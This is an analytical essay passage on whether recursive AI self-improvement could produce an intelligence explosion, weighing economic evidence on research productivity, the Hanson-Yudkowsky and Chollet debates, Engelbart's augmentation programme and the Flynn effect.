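In 1995 the economist Charles Jones pointed out that US growth rates had been fairly stable for a century, even though the number of researchers had risen enormously. If Romer's assumption were right, growth should have accelerated. Jones concluded that β is above 0, so steady growth needs a growing number of researchers. He suggested that technology had helped to supply them by allowing the population to grow exponentially. On this account a feedback loop does drive science, but it works by increasing the number of people, so it is only as fast as population growth.

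### Counting researchers

Jones and three colleagues later tested the idea in much more detail in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2017). They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 1,000 researchers used to produce growth of 2% a year and it now takes 2,000, research productivity has halved. They count researchers by dividing spending on research by the average earnings of men with a university degree. This measure includes spending on equipment and gives less weight to less talented researchers, who presumably earn less.

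Their best-known case is Moore's law. They treat transistors per chip as growing a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014 and add up the relevant research of more than 30 chip and equipment companies. The number of researchers rose 18-fold with growth steady, so research productivity fell by the same factor. Other ways of counting the research give factors from 8 to 26. Counting Intel alone gives nearly 350, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth. The journal version, Bloom and colleagues (2020), also reports the 18-fold rise.

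For the whole US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Nearly all of that fall comes from the increase in research effort, since growth slowed by less than half. Research productivity also fell in more than 85% of the companies studied. The decline was less steady in medical research, where productivity in two areas of cancer research rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell.

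The table below shows their estimates of β and the returns to research (r) that follow from them. They assume λ is 1, so r is 1/β. The crops have ranges because Bloom and colleagues measured research on each in two ways.

| Field | Change in research productivity per year | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Companies, on four measures of growth | −4.5% to −14.5% | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
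| Cotton | −3.4% or +1.3% | 2.5 or −0.9 | 0.4 or undefined |
| Whole economy | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Wheat | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Soybeans | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Corn | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |

### Why chips come out above 1

When growth is steady, r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research. Transistor counts grew by 35% a year and chip research by about 7%, which gives an r of about 5. For the whole economy, productivity grew by about 1.5% a year and research by about 5%, which gives an r of about 0.3. Assuming that λ is 1 does not affect these figures, because a lower λ lowers β in the same proportion.

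Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the rest of the economy, but transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so each doubling made the next one only about 15% harder. In the economy as a whole, a doubling of productivity makes further growth about ten times harder. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because companies hired so many researchers and made so much progress.

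In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a common sceptical argument, comparing research to fishing in a pond where nobody replaces the fish. He points out that a billion dollars of research produced over forty new drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s, and he uses Moore's law to argue that AI is unlikely to be an exception. The drug figures support him, but Moore's law is a poor choice because chips have by far the highest returns to research in Bloom and colleagues' table. Ideas for better chips did get harder to find, but chip technology grew much faster than the research staff did.

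The 5 is probably too high, though, because the calculation counts gains from advances in optics, chemistry and software that other people paid for as results of chip research. The figure also depends on the units. Halving the width of a transistor fits four times as many on a chip, so measuring progress by width halves the growth rate and lowers r to about 2.5, which is still well above 1.

Units also matter when asking whether ideas are getting harder to find. A note in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues more or less concede the point, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

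There is also evidence against Bloom and colleagues' reading. Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a study of US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, based on Census Bureau data. The study found that the returns to research had risen sharply and that new ideas had become obsolete faster. If so, companies are finding useful ideas as well as ever, but rivals overtake them sooner. However, Nintil mentions a 2020 study by Böing and Hünermund that applied Bloom and colleagues' method outside the United States and also found falling research productivity.

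### What the data can establish

The most careful check on these numbers is *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) of the research institute Epoch AI. They fitted the equation to Bloom and colleagues' data for the US economy from 1948 to 2014 and got an r of about 0.25, close to the original estimate. But the data did not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity growth (a λ of 0).

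The number of researchers and productivity both rose smoothly over the period, which makes it almost impossible to separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of harder ideas. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 66 years of data are worth about three independent observations for this purpose. Belief in the 0.3 therefore has to rest partly on reasons from outside the data, though it would be odd to conclude that research does nothing for technology.

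Stockfish, a free chess program, provides a cleaner test. Its developers test proposed changes on volunteers' computers, so the number of tests gives a daily record of effort, which can be compared with 255 measurements of the program's progress. Between 2013 and 2024 its r was about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Simply taking the ratio of the growth rates of progress and effort would have given 2.4, but that method works badly when growth is not steady. Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips use a similar ratio, although chip progress was much steadier.

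Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four other kinds of software, each from a single figure for progress and a count of published authors.

| Field | Middle estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Software seems to offer better returns than the economy as a whole, but three of these ranges include 1, and the estimate for Stockfish is not clearly below 1.

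Older estimates vary even more. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists values for the exponent on A, which is 1 − β, from 0.02 to 1.44. Taken literally, the highest figure implies that scientific progress would keep accelerating even with a fixed number of researchers, which plainly hasn't happened. Many of these studies measured ideas by patents. Patent counts depend partly on the law and companies' habits, so they may be a poor guide to how much technology improved.

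### Chollet's straight line

Chollet makes a stronger claim than the economists. In his 2012 essay *The Singularity is not coming*, he argues that scientific progress is linear, even though scientists build on past results and their number has grown exponentially. He expects a self-improving AI to stagnate for the same reasons.

Taken literally, linear growth is hard to reconcile with the idea production equation. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, the equation gives exponential growth in technology, however slow, for any λ and β above 0. Truly linear growth would imply worse returns to research than even corn breeders get.

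It is hard to tell from the US record whether productivity has grown exponentially or linearly. Productivity grew by about 1.4% a year from 1948 to 2014, which multiplied it by about 2.5. A straight line between the same two points is never more than about 11% away from the exponential curve. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in a 2022 paper, *Additive Growth*, that productivity has grown by roughly constant amounts. So Chollet could be right about this period even on the economists' own measure.

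Whether science is speeding up depends on what one counts. The number of papers published each year has grown exponentially, by roughly 4% a year. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet objects that this measures how many people work in science, and so the resources it uses. He prefers to count significant discoveries in each period, and cites work by the physicist Michael Nielsen that found no increase.

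Nielsen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison described a survey of this kind in *The Atlantic* in 2018. They showed scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and asked which was more important. The 93 physicists compared 1,370 pairs and rated discoveries from the 1910s to 1930s highest, with later decades somewhat lower. In chemistry and in medicine, the ratings rose slightly over time. Because science had grown so much, Collison and Nielsen concluded that each dollar and each scientist now achieves much less.

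The survey supports Chollet's view that the best discoveries are not getting much better. It cannot show that progress as a whole is linear, because the Nobel committees give about the same number of prizes every year, however many good discoveries there are. It is also unclear how scientists weigh an old discovery that later work depends on against a new one whose consequences are still to come. Even if discoveries are judged equally important, each might add the same amount to what people can do or raise it by the same percentage, and only the first would be linear.

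Computer chess shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a program gains 60 Elo points a year. The table gives its progress on the Elo scale, its odds of beating the original version, and its efficiency, meaning how much less computing it needs to play as well as the original. The last column uses Erdil and colleagues' conversion for Stockfish, in which about 99 points correspond to a doubling of efficiency.

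| Years | Elo points gained | Odds against the original | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 300 | 5.6 to 1 | 8 times |
| 10 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 66 times |

The same ten years of work are linear in the second column and exponential in the other two. Erdil and colleagues advise choosing whichever scale makes exponential effort lead to exponential progress. That is convenient for fitting the equation, but it means that progress appears exponential partly because of the scale chosen.

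Bloom and colleagues similarly define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, so a steady flow of ideas counts as exponential growth. Chollet would call the same flow linear. Both agree that science has needed exponentially more people to keep up a steady flow of discoveries. Chollet concludes that self-improvement does not lead to exponential progress, but by Bloom and colleagues' definition the steady flow is exponential progress, sustained by adding researchers.

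### Why the researchers get less done

Yudkowsky blamed science's recent linear progress on human bureaucracies, which he did not expect to hamper a single AI. In the reply that MIRI published, he wrote that people are "mostly just doing science wrong". Bad organisation may well waste much research. But research productivity also fell in the chip industry, where competing companies had strong reasons to organise their work well and kept Moore's law going for decades. Bad organisation could explain that fall only if it had grown steadily worse in nearly every company for more than forty years.

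The economist Benjamin Jones offered a different explanation in 2009. Inventors were getting their first patent later in life, and research teams were growing. He argued that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new, a problem economists call the burden of knowledge. Chollet makes the same point, noting that training takes longer and researchers' fields get narrower. This burden would affect even the best-run laboratory.

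Longer training alone cannot explain much of the decline, however. If researchers used to finish training at 25, now finish at 32, and retire at 65, their working lives have shrunk by 18%, whereas research productivity in the US economy fell by a factor of 41. Narrower fields and larger teams may have reduced productivity more, since people must spend time explaining things to each other, but the studies here do not separate that effect from the others.

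The burden of knowledge supports Yudkowsky's conclusion even though it competes with his explanation. He answered Chollet that every person has to start learning from scratch, whereas an AI could copy what an earlier one knew. If the burden of knowledge is the main reason for the decline, the decline comes from a limit on human researchers, and the record of human science is weak evidence of how an AI would do.

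The same does not hold if the easiest discoveries have already been made. In the AI Podcast interview, Chollet said that significant experiments in a field such as quantum mechanics need exponentially more expensive equipment, because scientists have already done the cheaper ones. An AI that knew everything physicists know would still have to build the equipment.

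## Better tools versus a better mind

Proponents of an intelligence explosion distinguish giving physicists better equipment from giving them better minds. Lathes, chip-design software and X-ray machines let people do more, but the people who chose the problems, judged the results and had the next idea kept the same brains. If an AI designed its own successor, the system doing the choosing, judging and inventing would improve as well.

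In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) expect this to begin once programmers build an AI that is better than people at designing AI. Such a system may have a reason to improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. But a reason to improve does not guarantee success, and the loop would still fade if its gain stayed below 1.

### What an AI could rewrite

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the 2008 blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over the difference between better tools and a better mind. Yudkowsky divided the work behind any solved problem into five levels.

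| Level | In a person | In an AI that can rewrite itself |
|---|---|---|
| Object level | Building a bridge | Writing a chess program |
| Knowledge | How gravity works | How chess programs search for moves |
| Metaknowledge | The scientific method | Ways of tackling programming problems |
| Cognitive level | The brain's own ways of learning, seeing and remembering | The algorithms that do the same jobs |
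| Metacognitive level, which designs the cognitive level | Natural selection | At first the programmers, later the AI |

His main example is memory. Suppose somebody asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming task, like writing a chess program, except that the AI's own memory may run on the old algorithm. If it does, the AI can install the new one and do its next task with a better memory, whereas a psychologist who discovers how human memory works still has the same memory afterwards.

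A better algorithm may not lead to a still better one. A faster memory might speed the AI up once and bring no further gains, as happens when a compiler compiles itself. "Better" is also hard to define when one design stores more and another retrieves faster. Yudkowsky replied that a sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for and could judge the trade-off, but that assumes the AI already has much of the ability in question.

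He thinks people underrate the cognitive level because they can't observe it in themselves and it hardly varies from person to person. He suggests comparing humans with chimpanzees to see it vary. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet people build rockets and chimpanzees don't. But this comparison overstates the brain's role. People had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed or wrote, so much of the difference must come from what they later learned and built.

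### Engelbart's programme

The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart tried to build a loop that ran through tools alone. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report he wrote at the Stanford Research Institute for the US Air Force, treated a person and the person's aids as a single system. The aids were of four kinds:

- artifacts, such as pens and computers
- language, meaning the concepts people think with and the symbols for them
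- methods of working
- the training people need to use the other three well

Engelbart doubted that intelligence limited people's effectiveness. He thought a concerted effort on the whole system could bring gains comparable to those in travel since horses and sailing boats. He planned to pursue the quickest gains first and use the extra effectiveness to achieve the next ones. He therefore recommended beginning with a system for computer programmers, whose work would produce the later systems.

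In a fictional part of the report, a user demonstrates the finished system and claims that three people working together with it are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without it. Engelbart had no measurements to support this figure.

His laboratory built a working version, the oN-Line System, and its staff wrote the system's own code and documents on it. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated it to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. They saw the first public showing of the computer mouse, along with linked text and video conferencing. But the laboratory lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Some of its members went to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which soon built a personal computer with a mouse.

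Engelbart's ideas spread around the world, but his laboratory never got ahead of everyone else. His admirers think nobody has properly tried his programme. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*, written for the sixtieth anniversary of Engelbart's report, holds that people have barely begun to achieve its potential. That may be true, but the institute exists to promote his work, and a programme still not properly tried after sixty years has at least failed to drive its own growth.

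### Why the laboratory did not pull ahead

Hanson introduced the case with an imaginary company called UberTool. It picks tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges when it is productive enough to take over most industries. Hanson thought Engelbart had come closer to this plan than anyone he knew of. Engelbart understood early that computer tools were especially good at improving one another, and he led a skilled team for years. Yet the tools did not seem to make the team radically productive, even at improving tools.

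Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He then asked why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, should be able to do what UberTool could not.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough, for two reasons. The first was that the tools helped with only a small part of the thinking. Suppose Engelbart expected a word processor to make people 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of the effort of writing goes into dealing with the typewriter. The real gain would then be 2%, because the hard part of writing is finding good arguments, which the word processor doesn't help with.

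The other reason was that most of the progress the laboratory relied on came from outside. If a team creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its total progress by 0.5%. Yudkowsky wrote that a 50% boost that leads to further boosts of 10% and then 1% can't beat a world with a thousand times as many brains. He wrote that things might have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

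Hanson and Yudkowsky both explain what happened in much the same way, saying that progress needed far more human work than one laboratory could do. They disagree about whether an AI could do that work itself. Hanson saw no reason to think that AIs would build on their own gains more easily than human teams with tools do. Engelbart's case cannot settle this, because his computers could do none of the work needed outside his laboratory.

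Hanson also objected to Yudkowsky's rough figure of 10% for how much computers help people with mental work. He asked whether an office worker with modern tools was really only 10% more productive than one in the 1950s, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only gains that people can reinvest in further gains, and that computer science might not be far behind where it is today if nobody had invented the mouse.

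Yudkowsky's figure still looks too low for programmers, judging by the programming exercise described earlier. His conclusion is better supported, because programmers' gains did not make compilers improve any faster. Programmers can become many times more productive at routine work without finding new ideas much more quickly.

### Cases near the line

Hanson also raised a more basic objection. Many innovations let people deliberately change something they previously had to accept, so he asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to the mind's own design. Some tools do seem to change how people think.

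Writing is done on clay or paper, outside the head, but it lets a person follow a much longer argument than they could by remembering every step. Engelbart tied a brick to a pencil to show how much this depends on writing being easy. He argued that if every pencil were that clumsy, people would have developed symbols that needed less movement, and their language and thoughts would have changed too.

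Yudkowsky would still class writing as a tool. Learning to read changes connections in the brain, but he counts a brain as constant as long as its basic ways of learning stay the same. By that definition, an invention can greatly speed up later discoveries without changing the mind. Modern science would be almost impossible without writing, though writing took thousands of years to have that effect.

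Mathematical notation is harder to place because people carry it in their heads. In ordinary numerals, 47 × 36 breaks into four small products, 1,200, 240, 210 and 42, which add up to 1,692. Anyone who knows the multiplication table can do this on paper. Roman numerals have no such procedure, so people who used them typically calculated on a counting board. Notation gives its users a new method of thinking, which Yudkowsky would call metaknowledge, so it falls between a tool and a mind and fits neither category.

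Search engines look more like simple tools. In 1962 Engelbart imagined a pocket device that could display a definition in under three seconds and asked how it would change people's vocabulary and schooling. If researchers spend a tenth of the working day looking things up, making search instant would raise their output by at most 11%. The benefit is larger if they take on questions they would not have attempted before, but they still have to choose those questions themselves.

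An AI that improves only the software around its language model comes closest to the line between better tools and a better mind. The model stays the same while its instructions, tools and stored notes change, as if a person had reorganised their office. The line matters less to some later writers. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* puts improvements made after a model's training in the same feedback loop as better algorithms and data. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines recursive self-improvement to cover both an AI that improves its own files and one that builds a new system, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

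SICA, the coding agent described earlier, improved a great deal with an unchanged model but struggled to find good new changes. The distinction between better tools and a better mind is therefore a poor guide to whether a change will lead to further improvement. That depends on how much the change helps to find the next one, whether it is made to the tools or to the model itself.

### If much of the mind is already outside the head

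Chollet and Vinding reject the view that our minds stay the same while our tools improve. Chollet imagines a very gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who would have spoken a language of perhaps 5,000 words, never learned to read, and met few intellectual challenges. As a result, that person would have solved far fewer problems than an equally gifted person today. If Chollet is right that most of our problem-solving ability lies in shared tools, people have been improving their own ability to make improvements all along.

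Vinding adds that part of the improver is already superhuman. Programs make calculations and illustrations that no person could make, and engineers in almost every field depend on them to design new tools. This has led to continued growth without an explosion. An older essay, *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, similarly argues that networks of people and machines design today's machines, and that both the machines and the networks are improving, so an explosion could have begun even if individual people are not getting more intelligent.

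This reply is convincing about the past. Thousands of specialists designed the latest processor, using software and libraries of old designs as well as their brains. The reply is less convincing about an AI, which could use the same software and libraries. If most of the ability is in those tools, the AI would start with most of it. Yudkowsky asked Chollet why progress should be slower for an AI that is directly connected to its tools.

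### One make of brain

In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky argued that the human record shows very little about what a different mind could do. He compared people to cars of a single make and model, with slightly different sizes and ornaments. He reasoned that if a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Natural selection could hardly favour such a rare combination, so any complex ability must be nearly universal. Even Einstein therefore had the same basic equipment as everyone else, and the most gifted people don't show how far a better design could go.

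Yudkowsky adds that people combine their thinking badly, besides having to learn everything from the beginning. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of opponents who discussed their moves on an online forum with help from four strong players. But chess suits a single mind, and even the most gifted person could not design a modern processor alone.

His favourite evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days in 2017 and surpassed everything people had learned about it over centuries. He asked, in a MIRI publication, why a more general system could not do the same to human methods of reasoning and science. But AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games against itself in those three days, and much of its advantage came from being able to practise that much. A person who played for 16 hours a day, at an hour a game, would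 need more than 800 years to play as many. Go also has exact rules and a clear winner, which most scientific research lacks.

### Measuring minds and tools separately

The argument becomes easier to test if minds and tools have separate places in the growth equation:

speed of improvement = k × M^a × T^b

Here M is the quality of the mind, T is the quality of its tools, and a and b set how strongly each affects the speed at which T improves. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas lowers b. While people do the improving, M hardly changes, so the growth exponent is b. If the mind improves in step with its tools, the growth exponent is a + b. With b = 0.3, an a of 0.5 gives 0.8, and each doubling of T still takes longer than the last. An a of 0.9 gives 1.2, and each doubling takes less time than the last. Improving the mind always raises the growth exponent, but it leads to an explosion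 only if a + b is greater than 1.

In these terms, Chollet and Vinding say that b accounts for most of what people have achieved. Their conclusion also requires a to be small, because the closer b is to 1, the less a better mind has to add for the loop to run away.

Yudkowsky made the opposite argument in 2008. He argued that unchanging brains had already produced exponential or slightly faster progress, which would put b at about 1 and make almost any improvement in the mind explosive. But the number of working brains kept growing. The estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply that, with a fixed number of researchers, b would be about 0.8 for computer chips and below −2 for the US economy. For an explosion, a better mind would then have to add more than 0.2 for chips and more than 3 for the economy. The estimates don't measure a, because the researchers' minds did not change much during the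 period.

An AI company could estimate both numbers by having an older and a newer model work on the same research problems, each once with an old set of tools and once with a new set. It would need to measure progress towards a better AI system, since an agent can score higher on coding tasks without getting better at finding improvements. If new tools produced most of the speed-up, Chollet and Vinding would be right about where the ability lies. If the new model produced most of it, and each new model raised the speed by at least as large a factor as the one before, that would support Yudkowsky.

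The company could also track how much of its progress comes from its own AI systems and how much from people, suppliers and rivals. Engelbart's laboratory depended heavily on the outside world, but Yudkowsky's argument requires an AI that does not. Rising scores on intelligence tests are a rougher version of the experiment, with people in place of models.

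## Schooling and rising test scores

For most of the twentieth century, each generation scored higher on intelligence tests than the one before and spent more years at school. If researchers became more able too, the century is a natural test of what happens when people improve along with their tools. Science and technology kept advancing but without runaway growth, which seems to count against an intelligence explosion. How strongly it does so depends on what the rising scores measured.

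### The Flynn effect

An IQ score compares a person with a sample of the population that took the same test when it was new. Test makers set the sample's average at 100 and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. In the 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, showed that later generations in many countries scored higher than earlier ones on the same tests. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect.

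*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost four million people between 1909 and 2013. Average IQ scores rose by 0.28 points a year, or about 30 points over the whole period. Scores rose by 0.41 points a year on fluid tests, such as number series and pattern puzzles, which need almost no prior knowledge, and by 0.21 on crystallised tests, such as vocabulary and general knowledge.

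The rise in test scores slowed after the early 1930s. Scores rose about 7 points a decade in the 1920s and early 1930s, 2 points around the Second World War, 3 points until the mid-1970s and 2.3 points after that. Crystallised scores hardly rose after 1987.

In some countries scores have since fallen. Norway has unusually good records because its army tested nearly all young men. *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg, 2019) reports that average scores rose from the men born in 1962 to those born in 1975, then fell among men born up to 1991. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) found both the rise and the fall among brothers, which points to causes in the environment. Some researchers had suspected that scores fell because less able parents were having more children. That would lower the average across families, but it would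 not make younger brothers do worse than older ones, because full brothers get their genes from the same parents. The study did not identify which environmental causes were responsible.

*The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, mentions reports that the rise in scores has reversed in 13 countries. In the United States, adults' average scores fell over 13 years, most steeply among people aged 18 to 22 and people with less education, according to ScienceAlert's *Are Americans Actually Getting Dumber?* SHARE-ERIC's *Europe's older adults are getting smarter each generation* describes a study of more than 128,000 people in which older Europeans' scores are still rising from one generation to the next, though unevenly. The declines are compatible with this rise because today's older people grew up while young people's scores were still rising.

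### What a year of schooling adds

Schooling increased over the same period. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found that Americans born in 1951 had about six more years of schooling than Americans born in 1876.

People who stay in school longer get higher test scores, partly because high scorers tend to stay. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combines studies that tried to separate this tendency from the effect of schooling on scores. The studies cover more than 600,000 people and use three kinds of comparison.

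| Who the studies compared | Gain per extra year of schooling |
|---|---|
| Adults with similar earlier scores but different amounts of schooling | 1.2 points |
| People affected and unaffected by a change in the law, such as a higher school-leaving age | 2.1 points |
| Children of nearly the same age on either side of the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 points |

The last figure is the least useful here because the children were about ten when they took the tests, many of the tests covered material that schools teach, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether the gains lasted into adulthood.

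At 1.2 to 2.1 points a year, six extra years would add 7 to 13 points, which is less than half of the Flynn effect. Even this estimate assumes every year adds the same amount, which nobody has tested rigorously. Researchers also do much of their training at university, where the evidence is weakest. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* questions whether higher education raises intelligence at all. Childhood tests measure ability imperfectly, so two people with the same early score may already differ before one of them goes to university.

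### The sceptic's inference

A sceptic can now argue that the quality of the mind, M in the equation that separates minds from tools, must have only a small effect, a, on the speed of progress. M rose for once, as people became better at thinking by two standard deviations and studied for much longer, yet progress did not accelerate. Bloom and colleagues estimate that American research productivity fell by a factor of 41 from the 1930s. Their method doesn't correct for a general rise in graduates' ability, so the fall happened despite any help from better minds.

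This works only if the scores measure abilities that research uses, and if the gains reached researchers and were large enough to notice. For the century to count as a feedback loop too, research must have helped cause the gains.

### General ability or particular skills?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists attribute this to a general ability called g, which some tests reflect more closely than others. Pietschnig and Voracek found that scores rose least on the tests they classed as reflecting g most closely.

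A stricter check is measurement invariance. A test is invariant if people of equal ability get the same score on average, whichever generation they belong to. If a vocabulary test from the 1950s uses words that have since gone out of fashion, a young person today would score lower than an equally able person in the 1950s. The test would not be invariant, and the change in scores would not measure a change in ability.

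In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), the Dutch psychologist Jelte Wicherts and his colleagues applied this check to five tests and concluded that rises in the underlying abilities could not fully explain the gains. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, reached a similar conclusion about the Norwegian army's test, which has not changed since 1954. They attributed the later decline mainly to word comprehension and numerical reasoning rather than general ability. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* cites a study that attributed the lower arithmetic scores to digital tools and the lower vocabulary scores to outdated words. If that is right, young Norwegians did not become less intelligent, and their parents' higher scores are doubtful evidence that the parents were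 more intelligent than the grandparents.

Not every study fits this account neatly. *To g or Not to g?* studied 1,187 American children tested between 1957 and 1999 and found no clear pattern in which subtests rose most. Still, it would be absurd to take the scores literally, since the average person in 1909 would then have had an IQ of about 70 by 2013 standards, in the range that doctors associate with intellectual disability. Pietschnig and Voracek reject that conclusion and think modern surroundings helped people develop particular abilities.

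Some of those abilities matter to science. Flynn liked to ask what dogs and rabbits have in common. A person in 1900 might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, whereas a person today would say that both are mammals. Sorting things into abstract categories is an intellectual skill that probably helps people become scientists. But schools can teach it, so it is more like mathematical notation than a better brain.

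### The top of the distribution

Most research comes from people with well above average scores, so a rise in the average matters less than what happened near the top. In Denmark, scores rose mostly among low scorers between the 1950s and the 1980s. The gap between high and low scorers also narrowed in other countries, including Norway, Spain and the United States, though studies of some countries found no narrowing.

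To show how much this matters, the next table gives the number of people who would score above 145 on the original scale, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| What changes | Average | Standard deviation | People above 145, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 15 | 13 |
| Everyone gains 10 points | 110 | 15 | 98 |
| The average gains 10 points, mostly because low scores rise | 110 | 12 | 18 |
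| Everyone gains 30 points | 130 | 15 | 1,587 |

A 10-point rise in the average could multiply the number of exceptional scorers by seven or leave it almost unchanged, depending on who gains. If everyone had gained 30 points, nearly one person in six would now have an ability that one in 740 had in 1909. It is hard to believe such a change could have gone unnoticed.

Some evidence suggests that the highest scorers did gain. In 2011 the psychologists Jonathan Wai and Martha Putallaz reported that scores among the top 5% of American schoolchildren had risen about as fast as everyone else's since the early 1980s, mainly in mathematics. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling helped those with genetic or social advantages about as much as the rest. But neither study followed the children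 into research careers.

*Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* reports that verbal arithmetic scores among Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers rose by 2.37 points a year from 1992 to 2007. That is about 35 points over 15 years, more than the general population gained in a century. Changes in recruitment or test preparation are more likely explanations than a large rise in ability.

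### From test scores to inventions

Even real gains in ability could be hard to see in the record of innovation. If greater ability had doubled each researcher's output over 70 years, the gain would have been about 1% a year, while US research effort grew by 4 or 5% a year. Erdil and colleagues could not separate the effect of adding researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find in those data, so they could hardly have detected a slow improvement in the researchers.

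IQ scores also have no natural unit. They give a person's position relative to other people, much as Elo ratings do for chess players, so someone who scores 130 does not have 30% more ability than someone who scores 100. Without a scale on which ability can double, nobody can use the Flynn effect to calculate a.

The economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann found that, across 50 countries between 1960 and 2000, income per person grew about two percentage points a year faster where scores on international mathematics and science tests were one standard deviation higher. If the Flynn effect's gain of two standard deviations had brought the same benefit, American growth would have been four points a year faster by the end of the century, but it did not speed up.

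Hanushek and Woessmann's figure probably cannot be transferred in this way. School tests measure knowledge as well as reasoning, and countries with good schools tend to have other advantages, such as competent governments. Some of the tests took place late in the period, when growth could already have paid for better schools. Poorer countries with well-taught workers can also grow quickly by adopting technology invented elsewhere, so their growth is weak evidence that better minds produce more new ideas.

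More direct evidence comes from individual inventors. The economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues matched Finnish men's patents to their army test scores and their parents' incomes. They reported in 2017 that a high score raised a man's chance of becoming an inventor almost five times as much as having a high-income father did. But they compared men in one country over a fairly short period. If high scorers invent more partly because they win a limited number of research jobs, raising everyone's score would add fewer inventions than this comparison suggests.

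Finnish records might support a better test. Army test scores there rose between 1988 and 1997 and then fell. If men tested in the highest-scoring years later produced more patents each than men tested earlier or later, after allowing for age and changes in the law, that would suggest the scores measure something needed for research.

### A loop with a 25-year round

If there is a feedback loop, it runs through children. Research produces wealth and knowledge, which improve food, medicine and schools. Children then grow up healthier and better taught, and some become better researchers, who produce more wealth and knowledge. Pietschnig and Voracek describe a similar proposal, in which prosperity, education and intelligence raise one another.

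Research clearly helped raise scores through vaccines and better farming, but many other causes had little to do with new discoveries. Governments made children stay at school, and teachers taught them what people already knew. Research also did harm. From the 1920s, engineers added lead to petrol to make engines run smoothly, and it damaged children's brains. By one estimate, restrictions on lead account for four or five points of the rise in American scores since the 1970s. In Pietschnig and Voracek's data, scores on fluid tests rose most but had the weakest link with economic growth, almost none.

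Part of the loop operates within a single life, because abler people stay at school longer and schooling raises their scores. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic differences between people to estimate both effects. About 3.6 more years of schooling, or one standard deviation, raised intelligence by 0.57 standard deviations, and the effect in the other direction was of similar size. If both are 0.57, one trip round the loop adds 0.57 × 0.57, or about a third, of the original improvement, and repeated trips add about half of it in total before the effect fades. This is a rough guide, since the estimate compares people in the same society and doesn't cover what researchers do for the next generation.

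The full loop takes at least 25 years, because a child has to grow up and train as a researcher, and longer if that researcher's discoveries then have to reach farms, clinics and schools. A century therefore allows at most four rounds. Even with a gain of 1.1, the fourth improvement would be only a third larger than the first, a difference that would be impossible to detect in data this uneven.

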